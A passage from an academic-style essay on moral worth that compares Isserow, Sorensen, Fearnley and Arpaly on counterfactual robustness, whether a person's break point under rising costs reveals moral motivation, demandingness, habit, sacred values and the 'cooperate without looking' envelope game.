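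On Isserow's own definition, a right action is non-accidental when the agent brings it about competently and acts from a non-instrumental concern for its rightness or for the features that make it right. The competence requirement excludes Cara, who wants very much to do her duty but has no idea whether she ought to donate to famine relief, and flips a coin to decide. She gets the right answer but deserves little credit for finding it. Competence in Isserow's sense requires only justified beliefs about what one is doing. Those beliefs can be justified even if they would have misled the agent in slightly different circumstances, so the competence requirement doesn't reintroduce a robustness requirement.

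On this definition, Jean does not do right by accident if she was justified in thinking that she ought to help. Isserow concludes only that luck is no reason to deny her credit, and leaves open whether she deserves any. The definition also fits a common attitude to devoted parents. An observer may admire the sacrifices a couple rightly make for their children, even while suspecting that the couple would wrongly refuse to let them lose a very small amount to greatly benefit many less fortunate children. On this account, the woman who gave £20 to feed the hungry can deserve credit for it, and what she would have done if asked for £200 matters only as a possible clue to her reasons.

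### Giving other situations some weight

Five years before Isserow, Sorensen (2014) argued in *Counterfactual Situations and Moral Worth* that what an agent would have done in other circumstances deserves some weight of its own. Sorensen groups possible circumstances into "situations", sets of nearby possibilities that differ only in morally trivial ways, such as the colour of somebody's suit. This allows five positions on how much each situation matters.

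| Position | The actual situation | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Actualism | Counts | Do not count |
| Equalism | Counts | Each counts just as much |
| Moderate Actualism | Counts more than any other | Count for something |
| Moderate Possibilism | Counts | At least one counts for more |
| Strong Possibilism | Does not count | Count |

Sorensen defends Moderate Actualism and uses the case of Veronica and Wendy to argue for giving the actual situation extra weight. Both are near a drowning toddler, but trees block their view. Either would attempt a rescue if she saw the child. The wind has an even chance of parting the branches for one or the other, and it happens to part them for Veronica, who jumps in. Sorensen thinks Veronica is more praiseworthy because she was actually moved to help and Wendy was not, and that this would be true even if the toddler turned out to be a large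 doll.

The case for also giving weight to what an agent would do in other situations rests largely on an example in which two men, Xavier and Yves, see a drowning toddler. In one version both rescue him, but Xavier would also have done so in every other situation considered, and Yves in none of them. In another version the rescue is extremely dangerous and unlikely to succeed, and neither man attempts it. Xavier would have gone in under any easier conditions, while Yves would not have helped even if it had taken only a brief and insignificant effort. Sorensen judges Xavier more worthy in both versions, and far more worthy in the dangerous one.

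The verdict on the dangerous version is hard to dispute, but it is about the two men rather than a right action, since neither has carried out a rescue. Sorensen uses "moral worth" for the admiration an agent deserves for traits as well as motives, and in that broad sense Xavier has more of it. Markovits and Isserow could agree that Xavier is the better man without changing their minds about the dog-lover.

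The version in which both men rescue the child is a better test because there are two right actions to compare, but it is hard to make sense of. If the child's danger really moved Yves, it is puzzling that the same motive would not lead him to help in any other situation. Sorensen admits in a note that some readers may find this hard to imagine, and invites them to suppose instead that Yves would help very rarely. But then his concern was presumably weak during the rescue, and Arpaly can explain why he deserves less credit by pointing to that weakness, which is a fact about the actual situation. A case would show that other situations matter in their own right only if the two men were moved in exactly the same way and differed only in what they would have done elsewhere.

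Sorensen also argues from luck. Zander is cruel, self-interested and callous, and would be kind to a stranger in exactly one possible situation. If that situation happens to be the actual one and nothing else counts, then Zander is morally worthy, which few people would accept. Here too, a defender of Strong Actualism can reply that the kindness may deserve a little credit while Zander deserves none of the admiration due to a kind person. But the argument holds for judging people, because one good deed is very little evidence of a person's character.

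Sorensen applies the view to Oskar Schindler, the factory owner who saved hundreds of Jewish workers from the Nazis. Schindler loved risk, and Sorensen wonders whether he would have completed a boring and mechanical rescue. Schindler also needed a moral conversion first, and the events that caused it would not have happened in many similar situations. Sorensen therefore thinks he deserves at most modest praise, though still more than Julius Madritsch, another factory owner, who did not attempt a rescue but might have in less complicated circumstances.

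Some of these doubts about Schindler are more serious than others. If he acted partly for the excitement, that is a fact about his actual motives, and Isserow would count it too. If he would have remained a profiteer had he never learned about the murders, that seems much less damaging, since many good people would have been worse without some experience that changed them.

Sorensen gives the situations only rough weights. The actual situation counts for considerably more than any other single one, but a large enough share of the others can outweigh it. Another situation counts for more if it is close to the actual one or if the agent's motives in it are particularly good or evil. Sorensen thinks the closeness of the situations matters more than their number.

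### Two motives for the same action

So far the agents have mostly had one motive each, but real helpers often have several. An action is overdetermined when the agent has two or more independent motives, each of which would have been enough on its own. Fearnley's example is a politician who volunteers at a food bank because she wants to relieve the suffering of people worse off than herself, and also because being seen there will help her career.

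Kant's readers have long argued about such cases, because he seems to deny moral worth to any action not done from duty alone. *Kant on duty in the groundwork* describes the main interpretations. Richard Henson took Kant to mean that the motive of duty must be enough by itself to produce the action. Herman thought that it must be the primary motive. Noa Latham replied that it makes no sense for a person to have several motives and be moved by only one, which leaves the severe reading, that duty must be the only motive.

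Henson's reading resembles Hutcheson's rule that a private advantage reduces the credit due only if the agent would have done less without it. An experimenter could check this by sending the photographers home and seeing whether the politician still came. Herman objected that a moral motive may be strong enough to produce the act alone, yet too weak to produce it when the other motive opposes it. Suppose that the newspapers, instead of printing a flattering story, plan to call the politician a hypocrite because her own welfare reforms drove people to the food bank. If her concern for the hungry has a strength of 3, the value of the publicity is 5 and the trouble of going is 2, she goes when there is no press, since 3 is more than 2. With bad press as strong as the good press would have been, the reasons against going total 7, and she stays at home.

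Requiring a moral motive to be sufficient can also be too strict. Arpaly describes a student who has always wanted to take calculus but doubts her abilities. When she learns that the course would satisfy a degree requirement, she is grateful for the push and enrols. She would not have enrolled without the requirement, but it would be unjust of her professor to treat her like a classmate who takes the course unwillingly. Her interest in the subject was real and contributed to her decision, and Arpaly thinks that moral motives can be mixed in the same way.

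Fearnley proposes the counterfactual right reasons thesis to account for both mixed motives and degrees of worth. Under this thesis, a right action has moral worth if the agent did it for the reasons that make it right and would also have done it for those reasons in a range of other circumstances. An agent who meets this condition deserves more praise the wider that range is. Only some overdetermined actions therefore have moral worth. If the politician's concern is so weak that she would stay at home in many ordinary circumstances where volunteering did not help her career, she deserves no credit for volunteering.

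If moral worth depends on what the agent would do in other circumstances, we need to know which circumstances count. Fearnley considers Aisha, who runs a marathon for charity. She would have dropped out if she had broken her ankle at the start line, but this takes nothing away from her run. Fearnley therefore counts only "normal worlds", in which circumstances match what usually happens and what is supposed to happen. This excludes the broken ankle, because runners seldom break an ankle at the start. Counting only circumstances close to the actual ones might not exclude it, since a loose shoelace might have been enough to cause the fall. Aisha's favourite running top might well be in the wash, so if that would have kept her at home, her motive was weak. Hostile press coverage of a politician is normal on both counts, because journalists often ridicule politicians and have a duty to scrutinise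 them.

The restriction answers the complaint that robustness demands too much. Fearnley also uses it against the dog-lover example, since a dog and a group of strangers very rarely need rescuing at once. But this makes moral credit depend on how common such emergencies are where the agent lives. In a town on a flood plain, where people and their pets regularly need rescuing together, the same woman's choice would fall within the normal range, and her rescue of the strangers on a day when the dog was safe at home would lose some of its worth. That is hard to believe, so the example still works as a counterexample in such a town.

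On Fearnley's account, a cost test would have to stay within the costs people normally face. Refusing to go on at an extraordinary cost would show nothing about moral worth, whether or not the refusal was excusable.

### Strength of concern and room to spare

Fearnley has a better argument against measuring worth by the strength of concern alone. Lola and Kirke each receive a £500 bonus and give it to UNICEF for good reasons. Lola gives hers at once, without temptation. Kirke badly wants to spend the money on himself and paces for hours before giving it up. Suppose we score Kirke's concern for the people he could help at 50 and his wish to spend the money at 49. Lola's concern scores only 40, but she has no competing desire. If praise depends on the strength of the concern an action expresses, Kirke deserves more. Fearnley thinks it is wrong to give Lola less credit because she wasn't tempted.

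With these numbers, a further inconvenience of 2 would stop Kirke, but it would take more than 40 to stop Lola, so her break point is far higher than his although she cares less. A cost test measures concern minus temptation, and the difference can be large because a person cares a great deal or because she doesn't much want money. Arpaly's qualification "other things being equal" covers this, since Lola and Kirke differ in how much they want the £500. But an experimenter will rarely know whether people differ in this way, and has to find out from something like a neutral control before concluding who cares more.

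At the end of her argument, Fearnley concedes that an action's worth depends on how robustly the agent was motivated, and that statements about what the agent would have done are only a way of measuring this. This brings her closer to Isserow than the name of her thesis suggests. The concession seems unavoidable. Suppose two women give £20 each out of exactly the same concern, and both would be willing to give £200. One of them has a miserly husband who would have hidden her bank card if the charity had asked for that much. She would then have given nothing, but her £20 deserves the same credit as the other woman's.

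### Goods that have to be robust

Some goods do seem to consist partly in what a person would do in other circumstances. Philip Pettit argues in *The Robust Demands of the Good* that friendship, love and respect are goods of this kind. Someone who helps you only as long as it suits him gives you help but not friendship, which requires him to be disposed to help you across a range of circumstances, including some in which it would be less convenient. If he would have dropped you at the first inconvenience, you never had his friendship, even if the inconvenience never came and you never found out.

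This is persuasive about friendship, because people want to be able to count on their friends. It is less clear that it applies to the credit someone deserves for a single action. If a stranger drives an injured cyclist to hospital out of concern for him, nobody expects her to help him again next week. Her action can be fully worthy even if it isn't part of a lasting disposition to help him.

In a recent paper, *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Arpaly rejects any such requirement for moral worth. She holds that worth comes from how a motive's content relates to morality, not from "statistical reliability or modal robustness". She imagines cheering up a sad student by telling him, truthfully, that somebody liked his work. She would have said so even if it had been false, which would have been objectionably paternalistic. Even so, she thinks classing her with the grocer would be harsh, because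 benevolence is connected with rightness in a way that profit is not. She still deserves at least some credit, even though she would have done wrong in a nearby case.

The paper's main argument raises a different difficulty for cost tests. Arpaly contrasts Diana, who wants to do whatever is right, with Deirdre, who cares about the things that in fact make actions right. Both behave well and might go on doing so even at great sacrifice, so a cost test might not distinguish them, but a change of belief would. If a clever teacher convinced both women that morality requires something they had rightly refused to do, Diana would start doing it, while Deirdre would go on refusing.

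Arpaly argues that Huckleberry Finn and Diana cannot both act with moral worth. If a concern to do right is what earns credit, then someone who does wrong while honestly trying to do right is not to blame. Her false moral belief excuses her, just as a false factual belief would excuse someone who gave a man poison thinking it was vitamins. But someone who gives a man vitamins thinking they are poison deserves no credit for helping him. By the same reasoning, Huck would deserve no credit for helping Jim, because he believes he is doing wrong. Those who think Huck does deserve credit must therefore deny that Diana's motive earns it.

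This conflicts with Isserow, who accepts both concerns, and with Tal and Tierney, who conclude from cases of wrongdoing that both can affect an action's worth. The step from vitamins to Huck is the most open to doubt, since someone might hold that moral ignorance removes blame but not credit. Arpaly thinks ignorance would then work in a very strange way. If her argument succeeds, a cost test could show that Diana and Deirdre both have a moral motive without showing which of them deserves any credit.

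### Evidence of worth, or part of it

These theories differ in practice when an experimenter already knows everything about why the woman gave her £20, including how much she cared. For Markovits, Isserow and Arpaly, what she would have done at £200 is then irrelevant, because it could only have been evidence about her motive. For Sorensen, what she would have done at £200 still matters, because it partly constitutes what she deserves.

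Sorensen's view is the weaker one as an account of single actions. The dog-lover and the miser's wife would both have acted differently if doing right had required a greater sacrifice, but neither deserves less credit for what she did. The view works better as an account of how to judge people, since Yves, who would do nothing to help a drowning child, is a worse man than Xavier even when neither of them could safely help.

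If the response to a higher price is only evidence, its value depends on when the experimenter collects it. The experimenter can't go back and ask the woman for £200 instead of £20. Asking her next week would require a new decision, and her motives may have changed by then. Arpaly imagines a teacher who was indifferent to his students until he read *Up the Down Staircase*, a novel about a school, and who has cared deeply about them ever since. If he now turned down a better-paid job to stay with his class, that would be good evidence about his teaching this year but no evidence about his teaching the year before.

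## When stopping is compatible with a moral motive

If the same teacher took the better-paid job instead, he might still care about his students. His own children may need the money. He may care about the class but want a bigger house more. Or he may be too exhausted to teach another term. These cases deserve very different judgments, but an observer who knows only the salary at which he left can't tell them apart.

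Sliwa's example of Jean, a driver, is simpler. Suppose Jean has promised to drive her friend to an important meeting, wants to spare her friend the embarrassment of missing it, and expects nothing in return. We stipulate that her motive is moral. In the first version, she has to give up a free evening. In the second, her employer announces an emergency shift and threatens to dismiss anyone who misses it. In the third, there is no shift, but on the way she passes a stranger drowning in a lake, and her friend will miss the meeting if she stops to help.

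### A lost evening

If Jean cancels because she would rather stay at home, she does wrong, since her friend is relying on her and an evening is a small thing to give up. But it doesn't follow that she had an ulterior motive. Arpaly describes Mary, who has promised to return a friend's book. Mary knows that being late will cause needless distress, but it is freezing outside, or she wants to finish writing her novel before her birthday, so she doesn't go to the post office. She cares enough to feel guilty and to avoid more serious breaches of trust, but not enough to make the trip. Her concern is real, but something else outweighs it. The psychologist Daniel Batson calls this possibility "overpowered integrity".

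Arpaly judges wrongdoers of this kind by how much indifference their actions reveal. The more moral concern it would have taken to do the right thing, the less blame a person deserves for failing. Giving up an evening takes very little concern, so Jean's refusal counts against her more than it would if helping required a greater sacrifice. Her refusal is evidence that her concern is weak, but not that she has none. Jean might well give her friend a lift to a custody hearing, because more would be at stake for the friend. That would give no new reason to a driver who had offered the lift only for the petrol money.

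### A lost job

If going would lose Jean her job, she may no longer have to go. Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is morally good but not strictly required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) gives J. O. Urmson's example of someone who throws himself on an exploding grenade to save others. On a widely held view, such acts are optional because of how much the agent would have to sacrifice. Arridge (2025), in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, illustrates this with a rescuer who can save a stranger's life. She may be required to do so if she would suffer only a graze, but may not be required to if she would lose a leg. If Jean's duty has lapsed in this way, she neglects no duty by not going, so nothing has overpowered her concern to do her duty.

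Scheffler (1994), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, proposes a rule for when a cost is large enough. Under his "agent-centred prerogative", people may give their own interests more weight than other people's, up to some fixed proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* uses a proportion of ten to one. If B is the good that an act does for others and c is its private cost, the agent then has to do it only if

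B > 10c

However, Jean has made a promise. Scheffler suggests in a note that people who make promises ordinarily give up the right to put their own interests ahead of those of the person they promised. They may break a promise if that would be better overall, but not if it would merely be better for them. Jean therefore may no longer give her job ten times its normal weight. She may cancel if dismissal would harm her more than her absence would harm her friend, which is probably true of most meetings. If the meeting is her friend's last chance to keep her home, Jean may have to go.

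According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers let private costs weigh against every duty, including the duty to keep promises, though a stronger duty takes larger costs to outweigh. Others think a benefit to oneself can never justify breaking a duty like promise-keeping, so they have to explain why private costs can excuse someone from helping but not from keeping her word.

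Stopping can be wrong and still be very poor evidence of a bad motive. Even if Jean ought to give up her job, her refusal would be little reason to think badly of her, because letting a friend down to keep a livelihood takes much less indifference than letting her down for a quiet evening. Arpaly applies the same reasoning to people who could have hidden Jews from the Nazis. She suggests that hiding them may have been a duty, but that it took such rare moral concern that people who failed to do it showed hardly any indifference and are not particularly blameworthy.

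People who did take that risk often say that they had to. Arridge discusses Margot, who sheltered strangers in the occupied Netherlands and whom the Gestapo arrested six times. "You had to act," she told the political scientist Kristen Monroe. Most people would say that what she did was heroic and that she didn't have to do it. Arridge argues that both views are right, because better people are morally required to do more. Selfless people care less about their own well-being when others are in need, and the less a person cares about some part of her well-being, the weaker her reason to protect it. A sacrifice too great to require of an ordinary person may therefore be required of someone like Margot. On this view, an experimenter would have to know how selfless Jean is before deciding whether she was entitled to stop, but her selflessness is close to what the test is supposed to measure.

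### A stranger in the lake

When Jean reaches the lake, the main harm from keeping her promise would no longer fall on her, because the stranger would die. If she can pull him out safely, she ought to do so and miss the meeting. Scheffler's rule about promises leads to the same conclusion, since breaking this one would be far better overall. Driving on would now count against her, because we would wonder whether she cared about people at all or only about her record of keeping appointments.

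A driver who let the stranger drown would score highest on a test that simply rewarded persistence. The test that Mao and colleagues proposed therefore makes sense only if the agent bears the cost. In practice, the cost often falls on others as well. If Jean has children to feed, losing her job harms them too, and she may protect it out of the same sort of concern that led her to make the promise.

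Jean's choice is harder if the rescue would put her own life in danger. She would not have to attempt it, but it would be strange to say her promise forbids the attempt. Kamm and Heyd (2023), in *Supererogation and Duty*, consider whether acts beyond duty may sometimes take precedence over duties. If so, Jean could either go into the water or call for help and drive on, and neither choice would count against her motive.

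### When Jean is unable to go

Jean may also stop because she can't go on. Suppose the drive comes after three days of double shifts and she falls asleep in her coat. She didn't decide that the evening was worth more than the promise. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. If Jean couldn't have foreseen her collapse, it doesn't count against her, no matter how hard the promise was to keep.

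Raising the cost of doing right can make a person unable to do it, which is a particular problem for a cost test. Someone who has to give up more and more sleep, or endure more and more pain, may eventually have no choice but to stop. One way to check is to offer a large private reward. If Jean would have got up for £10,000, she was able to drive and her concern for her friend was not strong enough. If neither the money nor a much more important meeting would have got her out of the chair, we can't tell from her failure how much she cares.

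The check works less well when the trouble is psychological. Arridge suggests that depression masks what people care about without changing it. A depressed Jean might ignore both the money and her friend while still caring about her friend just as much.

### How much a good person has to give up

Whether a personal burden excuses someone from helping depends heavily on how demanding morality is. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argues that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. His example is a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with the child's death. He thinks the same reasoning applies to strangers ten thousand miles away, and that people in rich countries ought to keep giving until giving more would cause them as much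 suffering as it relieved. He also proposes a weaker principle, which requires a sacrifice only when nothing morally significant would be lost, but he believes the stronger one is correct.

In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, Kagan writes that our ordinary moral intuitions "rebel" at the idea of unlimited sacrifice, though he complains that nearly everyone accepts this objection uncritically. Scheffler bases the objection on human psychology. People see the world partly through their own projects and relationships, and he thinks morality should leave room for these. Singer replies that giving our own interests extra weight just because they are ours conflicts with the impartiality that moral judgment requires.

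The two sides expect different behaviour from a good person. Suppose a lift would do somebody 100 units of good, and ignore any further harm from breaking promises. The impartial view in the table gives the driver's interests the same weight as anybody else's.

| Private cost of the lift | Impartial view | Ten-to-one prerogative, no promise | Ten-to-one prerogative, after a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
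| Below 10 | Must drive | Must drive | Must drive |
| Between 10 and 100 | Must drive | May stop | Must drive |
| Above 100 | Must stop | May stop | May stop |

On the impartial view, a good driver's willingness to help stays constant until the cost reaches 100, then drops to zero. She has to stop there because her own good counts too, and helping would do more harm than good. On the moderate view, a good driver who has made no promise always helps when the cost is below 10, but above that her willingness can vary with the cost in almost any way. One such driver might stop at 11 and another at 90, without either doing anything wrong.

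Suppose a driver who has promised nothing stops at 15. On the impartial view she has failed, because she valued her own good more than six times as highly as the other person's. On the moderate view she has done more than she had to. The same problem arises if the experimenter wants to measure only how much she cares. If she wants to do whatever is right and believes in the ten-to-one prerogative, she may stop at 10 because she thinks her duty ends there, even though she would give up far more if she thought she had to. Her break point then shows what she believes about morality, not how strong her concern is. Scoring her therefore requires a moral assumption, and an experimenter should state it or choose a case where the rival views agree, such as one where keeping a promise means losing an evening.

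The two sides sometimes agree. In the Bonn experiment, most of the anonymous participants took the money at some amount up to €200 instead of paying for treatment expected to save a life. That choice is wrong under Singer's principle, and it is hard to justify even with a ten-to-one weighting, since €200 is worth far less than a tenth of a life. A defender of these participants would have to argue that the duty to rescue someone nearby is stronger than the duty to give to charity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that supports this. A donor on her way to make an urgent gift that will save two lives comes across a drowning child, and many people think she must stop to help.

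Singer writes that most people are self-interested to some degree, so very few will do everything they ought to do. He could therefore accept Arpaly's point about strain and say that most people stop too early but still have some moral concern.

A driver who is repeatedly asked for lifts may refuse the eleventh, even if it is no more burdensome than the first, because she has already given up ten evenings. Many philosophers believe that past sacrifices strengthen a person's permission to stop, though never so much that she may let somebody die to save a pair of shoes. When an experimenter asks for a larger sacrifice at each step and the subject has to make each one, her later refusals may reflect the total she has given up rather than the size of the latest sacrifice.

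### The pattern to expect

A moral motive therefore predicts a finite break point that rises with the moral stakes, except in people who have reached the limit of what they can do. The break point need not rise in proportion to the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the prerogative that gives larger personal sacrifices more weight. A person may refuse to accept a headache unless the benefit to others is five times as great, but may refuse to lose her legs or her life unless it is twenty or thirty times as great. Suppose the weight is 5 for a sacrifice of 1 unit and 25 for a sacrifice of 100. The good at stake must then grow five hundredfold, from 5 units to 2,500, to raise the required sacrifice a hundredfold. If some sacrifices are never required, which Scheffler leaves open, a dutiful person's break point will eventually stop rising.

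The break point should also depend on who bears the cost. The model of the two volunteers can include this. Let h be the harm that helping does to third parties, measured in the same units as the stakes, and assume that the volunteers care equally about everyone affected. Then

c* = w(s − h) + r

Suppose the charity kitchen gets its food by diverting it from another charity, so that every shift leaves as many people hungry as it feeds. With s and h both at 1, A's break point falls from 8 hours of travel a week to 2, which is what the free dinner is worth to her. B's falls only from 10 to 9. If each shift left twice as many people hungry as it fed, A would refuse to work there even if the kitchen were next door, while B would still travel up to 8 hours a week to see the date.

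## Persistence that has another source

Volunteer B travels to the kitchen to see a date, whom an experimenter can send elsewhere. Other people keep doing the right thing when it requires sacrifice, without expecting any reward, and some of them have no moral motive either. Others have one, but they persist so easily that their persistence doesn't show how much they care.

### Habit and a blind work ethic

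Psychologists who study animals distinguish purposive actions, which an animal performs for their results, from habits, which a familiar situation sets off. Mao and colleagues cite a 1985 paper by Anthony Dickinson for the usual test, which is whether the behavior stops when the reward loses its value. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for sugar, and an experimenter then feeds it sugar along with something that makes it ill. The rat should now press less if it was pressing to get sugar, but if it was pressing from habit, it will go on even though it no longer wants the sugar.

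Habit complicates the use of devaluation to look for moral motives. If a volunteer still turns up after the date has left, she may want to feed people, but after ten years of catching the same bus every Tuesday, she may also be acting out of habit. Raising the cost may not settle the matter, since someone who isn't thinking about the result may not be thinking about the cost either.

To tell a moral motive from habit, an experimenter has to make the usual action useless for the moral goal. Suppose the organisers tell every volunteer that the kitchen has flooded and will serve no meals this week. A volunteer who wants to feed people will stay at home or ask where else she can help, while one who acts from habit may set out for the kitchen before she remembers that it is closed.

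If Steve, Arpaly's teacher with twenty-six years of perfect attendance, is moved by a blind work ethic, his motive is harder to detect. He knows what he is doing, and he might give up an expensive hobby as quickly as anyone else, so a neutral control based on hobbies would not reveal it. Arpaly's fireworks factory example does, because it keeps what Steve responds to, the fact that the task is his job, but removes the students. A practical version would compare his attendance at lessons with his attendance at compulsory meetings that help nobody. If he attends both with a migraine, his attendance at lessons is little evidence of devotion to his students.

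### Soldiers who are not afraid

Aristotle, as Arpaly paraphrases him, had a similar worry about courage. A man who defends his city earns no praise, even if his motive is pure, if he can do it only because he is pathologically fearless, drunk, or so skilled a soldier that war doesn't frighten him. A man who has to force himself to fight is partly virtuous. The brave man cares more about what is right than about his life, and fears disgrace more than death.

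Unlike Kant's grocer, the fearless soldier may care about the city. But like Lola, who gave away her bonus without being tempted to keep it, he can persist even if his concern is fairly weak.

A man who defends his city under enemy fire may persist because danger hardly bothers him, rather than from a moral motive. An experimenter could check this with a morally neutral control, by asking whether he would run through the same fire as readily to fetch his tobacco. If he would, the danger was never much of a deterrent to him.

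The neutral behaviour has to carry the same kind of cost as the moral one. A man who is reckless with his life may be careful with his money, so offering him trivial goods at rising prices would not reveal his recklessness. He also has to be in the same state for both tests. If he was drunk when he defended the wall, his refusal to fetch tobacco when sober doesn't show that he defended it for moral reasons.

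### A punishment nobody can outbid

Early in Plato's *Republic*, the elderly Cephalus says that people who expect to die soon start to worry about the stories of punishment in Hades and look back over their lives for wrongs they have done. He values his wealth largely because it lets him die without debts to gods or men. If fear is his only reason for paying what he owes, his motive is instrumental, but the penalty he fears is worse than any loss an experimenter could impose. Someone who believes that lying leads to eternal torment has a selfish reason to be honest, whatever they lose by it in this life.

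The usual controls would not reveal fear of divine punishment. A believer may be as careful about bus fares as anyone else, so he passes a neutral control. Taking away his pay or his good name makes no difference, and neither would making him invisible with Glaucon's ring, since the gods can presumably still see him. Removing what makes the action right also fails to reveal the motive. If a friend releases him from a promise, he no longer expects punishment for breaking it, so he stops when a conscientious person would. If he expects worse punishment for worse wrongs, his break point also rises with the moral stakes.

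Only a change in what a believer thinks about divine punishment could show whether he is honest from fear or from moral concern. Some people lose their faith, and an observer might see whether they become less honest. That comparison is uncertain, because a person who thought of morality as God's commands may lose his belief in right and wrong along with his fear.

### Values that people refuse to sell

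Some people refuse to trade certain things for money at all. Psychologists call these things sacred values, whether or not they have anything to do with religion. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, measured such refusals with real payments. They gave 43 adults 62 pairs of opposite statements and asked them to choose the one in each pair that described them. Some pairs were trivial, such as being a Coke or Pepsi drinker. Others were about believing in God or being willing to kill an innocent person.

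Afterwards the researchers announced an auction. For each answer, participants could name a price between $1 and $100 at which they would disown it and sign the opposite, or they could keep it out of the auction. A roll of two ten-sided dice gave a number up to 100. If it was higher than the asking price, the participant sold the answer for that many dollars. Overpricing an answer could only lose participants a sale they would have wanted, so they had a reason to name their true price. The researchers classed an answer as sacred if the participant kept it out of the auction.

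On average, participants put 59% of their answers up for sale, but the share ranged from 8% to 100%. The most common responses were to ask for $1 and to refuse to sell. When 28 participants repeated the choices six to fourteen months later, they gave the same answer for 96% of their sacred values. They said they had decided on the basis of right and wrong for 73% of these values, compared with 28% of the answers they were willing to sell.

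The trivial pairs worked as a kind of control. The same person might disown Pepsi for a dollar but refuse to disown God, so indifference to money can't explain the refusals. But refusing cost very little. Each participant received the average result over all items, sold and unsold. With 62 items and an average roll of about $50, offering one more answer for $1 would have added only about 80 cents to the expected payment. Berns and colleagues acknowledge that each item was worth little, but argue that a higher limit would not have changed much, because asking prices became rarer as they approached $100. That is weak evidence about people who wouldn't name a price, since someone who refuses to sign away a belief for 80 cents might still do it for £10,000.

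The researchers scanned participants' brains before telling them about the auction. The scans showed more activity for the sacred values in regions associated with judging right and wrong and with retrieving rules. Berns and colleagues conclude that people treat such values as rules and do not weigh the consequences. If so, we also need to ask what the rules require, because people can hold a terrible rule as firmly as a good one.

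Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, studied 30 men in and around Barcelona who supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks. They chose only men who approved of violence against civilians and said they were willing to advocate or use violence themselves. A value counted as sacred if the man refused any material incentive to give it up and was not swayed by other people's opinions. One of the values was that nobody should ever caricature the Prophet Muhammad. On a seven-point scale, the men's willingness to fight and die averaged 6.6 for sacred values and 3.8 for other values that mattered in their community. The men also answered faster about sacred values.

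The men only stated their willingness to fight, and none of them had to. Their answers also depended partly on what they believed others thought. The researchers showed them false ratings, presented as the average opinion of Barcelona's Pakistani community. When these ratings were two points lower than a man's own, his willingness tended to fall, for sacred and ordinary values alike. He may have wanted to fit in, or taken his community's opinion as a reason to reconsider.

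Suppose, however, that the men meant what they said. They would accept death, a far greater personal loss than the €200 that most anonymous donors in Bonn would not give up. Their lower ratings for ordinary values suggest that they weren't reckless about everything. By the standard of persistence they would do better than almost anyone, in a cause that includes killing civilians. Some of them may sincerely want to do what is right, as Arpaly's extremist Ron does. This kind of test can't correct their idea of what is right, because its designer has to decide beforehand which actions are right. But an experimenter can check whether harm to other people influences a man at all, by seeing whether his willingness falls when he learns that the attack would also kill children.

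### The envelope game

People admire those who help without weighing what they stand to lose, so a self-interested person can benefit from helping this way. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) give the example of a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper. This colleague makes a better impression than one who first asks "how many pages does it have?", even if both then do the work. They trace the idea to the biologist Robert Trivers, who thought that people should distrust someone who makes amends out of calculation, because the same calculation may lead that person to cheat next time.

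Their "envelope game" has two players and may last for many rounds. Each round goes as follows.

1. Player 1 receives an envelope stating how much she would gain by defecting, which means letting player 2 down. This temptation is low with probability p, which is more than a half, and otherwise high.
2. She decides whether to look inside.
3. She cooperates or defects.
4. Player 2, who has seen both decisions, continues the relationship or ends it. If he continues, there is another round with probability w.

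Cooperation pays player 1 an amount a and player 2 an amount b. Defection pays player 1 either c_L or c_H, depending on the temptation, and both are more than a. Player 2 then gets d, which is a loss. The game assumes that this loss is large enough to make a partner who cooperates only when the temptation is low worse than no partner:

pb + (1 − p)d < 0

Suppose that player 2 leaves as soon as player 1 looks. If she never looks and always cooperates, she can expect a + aw + aw² and so on, which adds up to a/(1 − w). If she looks, this round will be her last, so she might as well defect whatever the envelope says. On average that earns her p·c_L + (1 − p)·c_H. She therefore does at least as well by not looking if

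a/(1 − w) ≥ p·c_L + (1 − p)·c_H

When this holds, cooperating without looking is an equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Another equilibrium is for the pair to always defect and always leave.

If player 2 doesn't mind her looking and leaves only when she defects, she can cooperate through the low temptations and wait for a high one. Cooperation in every round is then an equilibrium only under a stricter condition:

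a/(1 − w) ≥ c_H

Suppose that a = 1, w = 0.9, p = 0.9, c_L = 3 and c_H = 30. The relationship is worth 10 to player 1, and the average temptation is 5.7, so she does better by not looking. If she could look without losing her partner, she would take the 30 whenever it was offered. For player 2, let b = 1 and d = −20. He would lose an average of 1.1 per round with a partner who gave in to high temptations, so he has good reason to insist that she doesn't look.

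In this example, player 1 cares only about her own payoffs. Yet in one round out of ten she gives up 30 to keep a relationship worth 10. Anyone who opened the envelope afterwards would see that she gave up three times what she stood to gain, and might well conclude that she cared about player 2.

Cooperating without looking at the cost works as a strategy only if a person can't look in secret. Hoffman and colleagues think this is realistic in at least some situations, because people weighing costs ask questions and hesitate, and deliberation raises the heart rate and widens the pupils. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) extends the argument to a game without repeated rounds, where not looking makes a person a more attractive partner.

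This strategy can spread without anyone working it out. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which strategies that did better became more common, as they might through evolution, learning or imitation. When the condition held, some populations settled on cooperating without looking. Real people might learn in the same way to feel that it is wrong to weigh what they could lose by cooperating.

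Hoffman and colleagues think that authentic altruism is possible because people who think only about the good they do for others win enough trust to outweigh even the risk of a martyr's death. Their explanation is about where altruism comes from, not what an altruist wants. If evolution or upbringing gave a woman a sincere concern for others because trusted people do well, she still has a moral motive. Reputation is a rival motive only if she herself avoids counting the cost in order to be trusted. But as long as someone is watching, the sincere woman and the strategic one may behave identically.

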